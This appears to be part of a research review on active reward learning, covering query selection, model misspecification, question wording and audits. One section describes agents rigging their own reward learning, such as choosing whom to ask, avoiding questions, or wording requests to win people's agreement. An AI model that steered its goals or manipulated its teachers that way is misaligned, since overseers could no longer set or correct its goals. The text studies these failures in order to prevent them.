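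*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) describes the same trade-off for models of the teacher, using the example of a person demonstrating how to drive safely. If the agent assumes that the person drives perfectly, fewer reward functions fit the demonstrations than if it allows for poor driving. This reduces the error that the agent can measure, but it may increase the error from the assumption itself, which the agent can't measure.

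The Boltzmann formula is doubtful even as a description of careful people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that following it exactly would require knowing the value of every action perfectly. The choice of reward model also matters. In simulations with actively chosen questions, *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that a linear reward model's error in predicting preferences never fell below 10 percent, while a more flexible model kept improving.

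### Query rules that allow for mistakes in the model

A designer can also change how the agent chooses its questions. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (2025) separates the error caused by a wrong model from how much the choice of questions amplifies that error. The paper proposes a rule for choosing questions that are typical as well as informative. In experiments with a wrong model, this rule did better than choosing by information gain alone.

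*Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025) deals with answers that are sometimes corrupted. A standard information rule that doesn't account for corruption fails to identify which areas need more exploring, so questions are wasted. The paper's method uses a more robust form of Bayesian updating both to choose the questions and to interpret the answers.

In robotics, the agent's beliefs may be wrong before it asks anything. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) describe a person teaching a robot to carry a mug of coffee. The person carefully keeps the mug away from a laptop but mostly ignores how close it gets to people. The robot may conclude that distance from people hardly matters, and then has to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

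Their robot instead divides the task's features into three groups before it asks questions. It keeps what it has learned about features the person demonstrated carefully, such as the distance from the laptop, and discards what it has learned about neglected ones, such as the distance from people. It assumes that irrelevant features, such as the distance from an apple, have little or no effect on the reward. When it then chooses questions by information gain, it asks about the neglected features. In simulation, this method did up to 30.8 percent better than the standard one when the robot could ask only a few questions.

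The robot also tells the person which features to focus on. In a user study, both the revised beliefs and these explanations improved the reward the robot learned, and each made the other more effective. But the robot then interprets every answer as if the person had ignored all other features. If the person instead chooses between two paths based on how close they come to the laptop, the robot will draw the wrong conclusion about people.

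### Cases that the model cannot learn

An agent can also waste its questions on cases it cannot learn from. In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) compared eight methods of choosing training examples for programs that answer questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets. The methods did little or no better than random choice, and sometimes did worse.

Between 25 and 30 percent of the examples in these datasets were of kinds the models couldn't learn. Some required the model to read words on a car or know what a symbol meant, and others had several correct answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" when the shelf held several things. The models stayed uncertain about such examples however many labels they received, so the selection methods kept choosing more of them. The agent that keeps asking about the jail makes a similar mistake, but the answer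 to its question is random, whereas the answers to these examples may be clear to a person.

When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the examples, mostly unlearnable ones, the selection methods became two to three times as efficient as random choice. Removing a quarter or a tenth helped less. But the team could identify the unlearnable examples only by first training a model on all the labels, which defeats the purpose of selecting what to label.

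These experiments did not involve preferences, but a reward model that lacks an important feature could have the same problem. For example, a model that can't represent the interaction between two drugs will stay unsure about prescriptions that combine them. Dropping those cases would make the remaining questions more useful, but would also remove some of the most dangerous cases from the training data. Karamcheti and colleagues suggest building systems that recognise such cases and decline to answer. A system that gives medical advice would then refer the patient to a person.

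### An agent that steers its own learning

So far, the agent has been trying to learn the right goal and failing. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, consider an agent that can gain by learning the wrong one. Their argument rests on five premises:

1. The agent learns its reward function and pursues it at the same time.
2. What it learns depends on its history, which includes the questions it chose to ask.
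3. It judges a plan by how well it expects to do under the reward function it will have at the end.
4. Some reward functions are easier to satisfy than others.
5. The agent's choices can change which reward function it should expect to end up with.

Such an agent can raise its expected score by steering its learning towards an easy goal. In symbols, the value of a policy π is

value(π) = Σ over histories h of P(h | π) × Σ over R of P(R | h) × R(h)

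and π affects both how much reward the agent collects and which R it counts.

The paper's example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and accepts the answer as final. A child who aims to become a banker gets 10 points, and one who aims to become a doctor gets 1. If the child already knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", choosing whom to ask amounts to choosing the goal, so the child asks the mother. The child would still ask her if doing so lost the child a point, since 9 is more than 1, even though asking the father would then be better by a point under either goal.

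Armstrong and colleagues call this learning process riggable and define two conditions that rule rigging out. The weaker is that a process is unriggable if the average reward function the agent expects to learn is the same for every policy:

Σ over h of P(h | π) × (average R given h) does not depend on π

The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable. Some fact about the world μ must determine the right reward function, or at least its probability, and the agent's history can only provide evidence about that fact:

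P(R | h) = Σ over μ of P(R | μ) × P(μ | h)

If the parents always agree but the child doesn't know what they will say, the process is uninfluenceable, because asking either of them reveals the same fact. If each parent's answer is an independent coin toss, the process is unriggable but not uninfluenceable. The child can't shift the average, because it has an even chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. But if the parents would disagree, no fact settles the right career, because asking one would make the child certain of banking and asking the other would make it certain of medicine.

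An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable, but an unriggable one can still go badly wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if the other side wins instead. Either way, there is a one-half chance that the reward will be for a white win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the switch.

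Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example on a small grid, where the agent loses 0.1 points with every step. They treated the mother's answer as correct. The standard agent follows the rule above. The other agent pursues the goal it would have learned by going straight to the mother, whatever it actually does.

| Parents' answers | What the standard agent does | Its true reward | Reward of the other agent |
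|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", both known | Walks to the mother to hear what it already knows | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", both known | Avoids both parents and goes for the banker's money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Unknown and independent | Asks the father, who is closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the second row, the standard agent asks nothing because an answer would commit it to the harder goal. As long as it doesn't ask, it counts each career as half right and expects 4.9 points.

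The second agent uses a counterfactual remedy, which makes any learning process uninfluenceable. It is like telling an agent to pursue whatever goal someone would have written down if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can write a note of its own, but that doesn't change what the person would have written. However, designers have to settle the whole procedure in advance, including what counts as asking. Armstrong and colleagues add that a learning process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who rule out rigging completely can't correct the process while it runs.

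An agent that treats answers as evidence about a fixed goal and models its teacher correctly meets the stronger condition. By its own calculations, its average belief after asking a question equals its belief before asking. The danger comes when the agent learns how people react to its questions but still takes their answers at face value.

Suppose a robot could save 8 minutes by crossing a carpet. It has found that people agree 80 percent of the time when it asks "May I take the quick way?" and 40 percent of the time when it mentions the dirt. If it treats any agreement as permission, the first wording saves 6.4 minutes on average and the second saves 3.2. It will choose the first wording, although people feel the same about their carpets either way.

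### Wording and order

The wording of a question changes people's answers, even when their goal stays the same. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught people a driving game with fixed rewards. The vehicle lost 1 point for every move and gained 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. The participants then compared short stretches of driving.

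Learning programs can interpret people's comparisons between stretches of driving in different ways. The common formula assumes that people prefer the stretch that collects more points. Another assumes that they prefer the one with less regret, which is how far the driving falls short of the best possible. A vehicle that picks up a coin while heading away from its destination may do well by the first formula and badly by the second.

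When the researchers showed each stretch's points or regret on the screen to groups of about 40 people, people's choices moved significantly towards the displayed measure. In another experiment, with nine people per group, the researchers changed only the question. People who were asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" gave answers that fitted the points formula slightly better, and the difference was statistically significant. Asking which path reflected better decision-making had no significant effect.

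In a version of the game that involved chance, a new question significantly moved people's answers towards a formula the researchers had not been aiming for. Designers therefore can't assume they know how a change in wording will affect people's answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues see the wording of questions as a way to improve reward learning, and programs often did learn better rewards when the question suited the formula. But an agent that chose the wording itself could change what it learned without learning more about what people want. The paper also cites research in which people who knew their answers would train a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it the behaviour they thought it should have.

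These experiments did not vary the order of the questions. Survey researchers know that an earlier question can influence the answer to a later one, and they often shuffle the questions so that these effects average out. An adaptive agent can't do this freely, because each question depends on the previous answers. If a car begins with questions about crashes, its passenger may then give more cautious answers about ordinary lane changes. The car could check for this by repeating a few questions later in the session, but it would have time for fewer new ones.

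### What random questions and audits cost

The simplest protection against sampling bias is to give every case some chance of selection. Farquhar and colleagues suggest two ways to adapt a rule that always picks the highest-scoring case. The agent can pick each case with probability proportional to exp(score/T), where a higher T makes the choice more random. Or it can choose cases at random for a fixed share, ε, of its questions and pick the highest-scoring case for the rest.

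A fixed random share will use most of its questions on routine cases. It also puts great weight on a few answers. With ε = 0.1, N = 1,000 and 100 questions, about 10 answers come from the random share. Each of these has a weight between 9 and 10, while the other 90 have almost none. The 10 random answers carry about 95 percent of the total weight, and a single mistake among them adds more than 9 percentage points to the estimated error rate. A rule that spreads its choices more evenly avoids this but directs fewer questions at the cases with the highest scores.

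Yan, Chaudhuri and Javidi (2019), in *The Label Complexity of Active Learning from Observational Data*, describe the same problem in medical records, where doctors may rarely have given a treatment to certain patients. One remedy is to leave out any answer whose weight exceeds a limit, which makes the estimate steadier but brings back some of the bias. In the example with ε = 0.1, a limit of 5 would remove all the random answers. Yan and colleagues therefore raise the limit as the data grows.

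Combining batches selected by different rules can also make the estimate steadier. Suppose a targeted rule had a 1-in-1,000 chance of picking a certain case, and a random rule applied to an equally large batch had a 1-in-20 chance. If the targeted rule picked the case and its batch were used alone, the answer would count 1,000 times. Treating the two batches as one sample gives the case an average chance of 2.55 percent, so the answer counts about 39 times. Developers who already collect some random labels can combine them with their targeted ones.

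The clearest evidence for a claimed failure rate is a random audit of cases that nobody used for training. The labels from that audit can't also be used to improve the model, and showing that failures are rare takes a great many of them. If 1,000 random checks find no failure, developers can be 95 percent sure that the rate is below 0.3 percent. To be equally sure that it is below 1 in 100,000, they would need about 300,000 checks without a failure. At five minutes per check, Gleave and Irving's estimate for a comparison, that is more than 12 years of full-time work. Developers can reduce the number of checks by sampling risky groups more heavily and weighting the results, as in the opening example.

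Choosing questions at random doesn't make people's answers more accurate. Sloman and colleagues recommend some exploratory questions to guard against a wrong model, and in the car example, answers about lane changes would have exposed the conflict. But if people misjudge emergency manoeuvres, they will also misjudge the randomly chosen ones. An audit that uses the same clips and wording as the training would produce the same errors, so auditors would have to show people the consequences of each manoeuvre or give them more time to decide, which adds work to every check.
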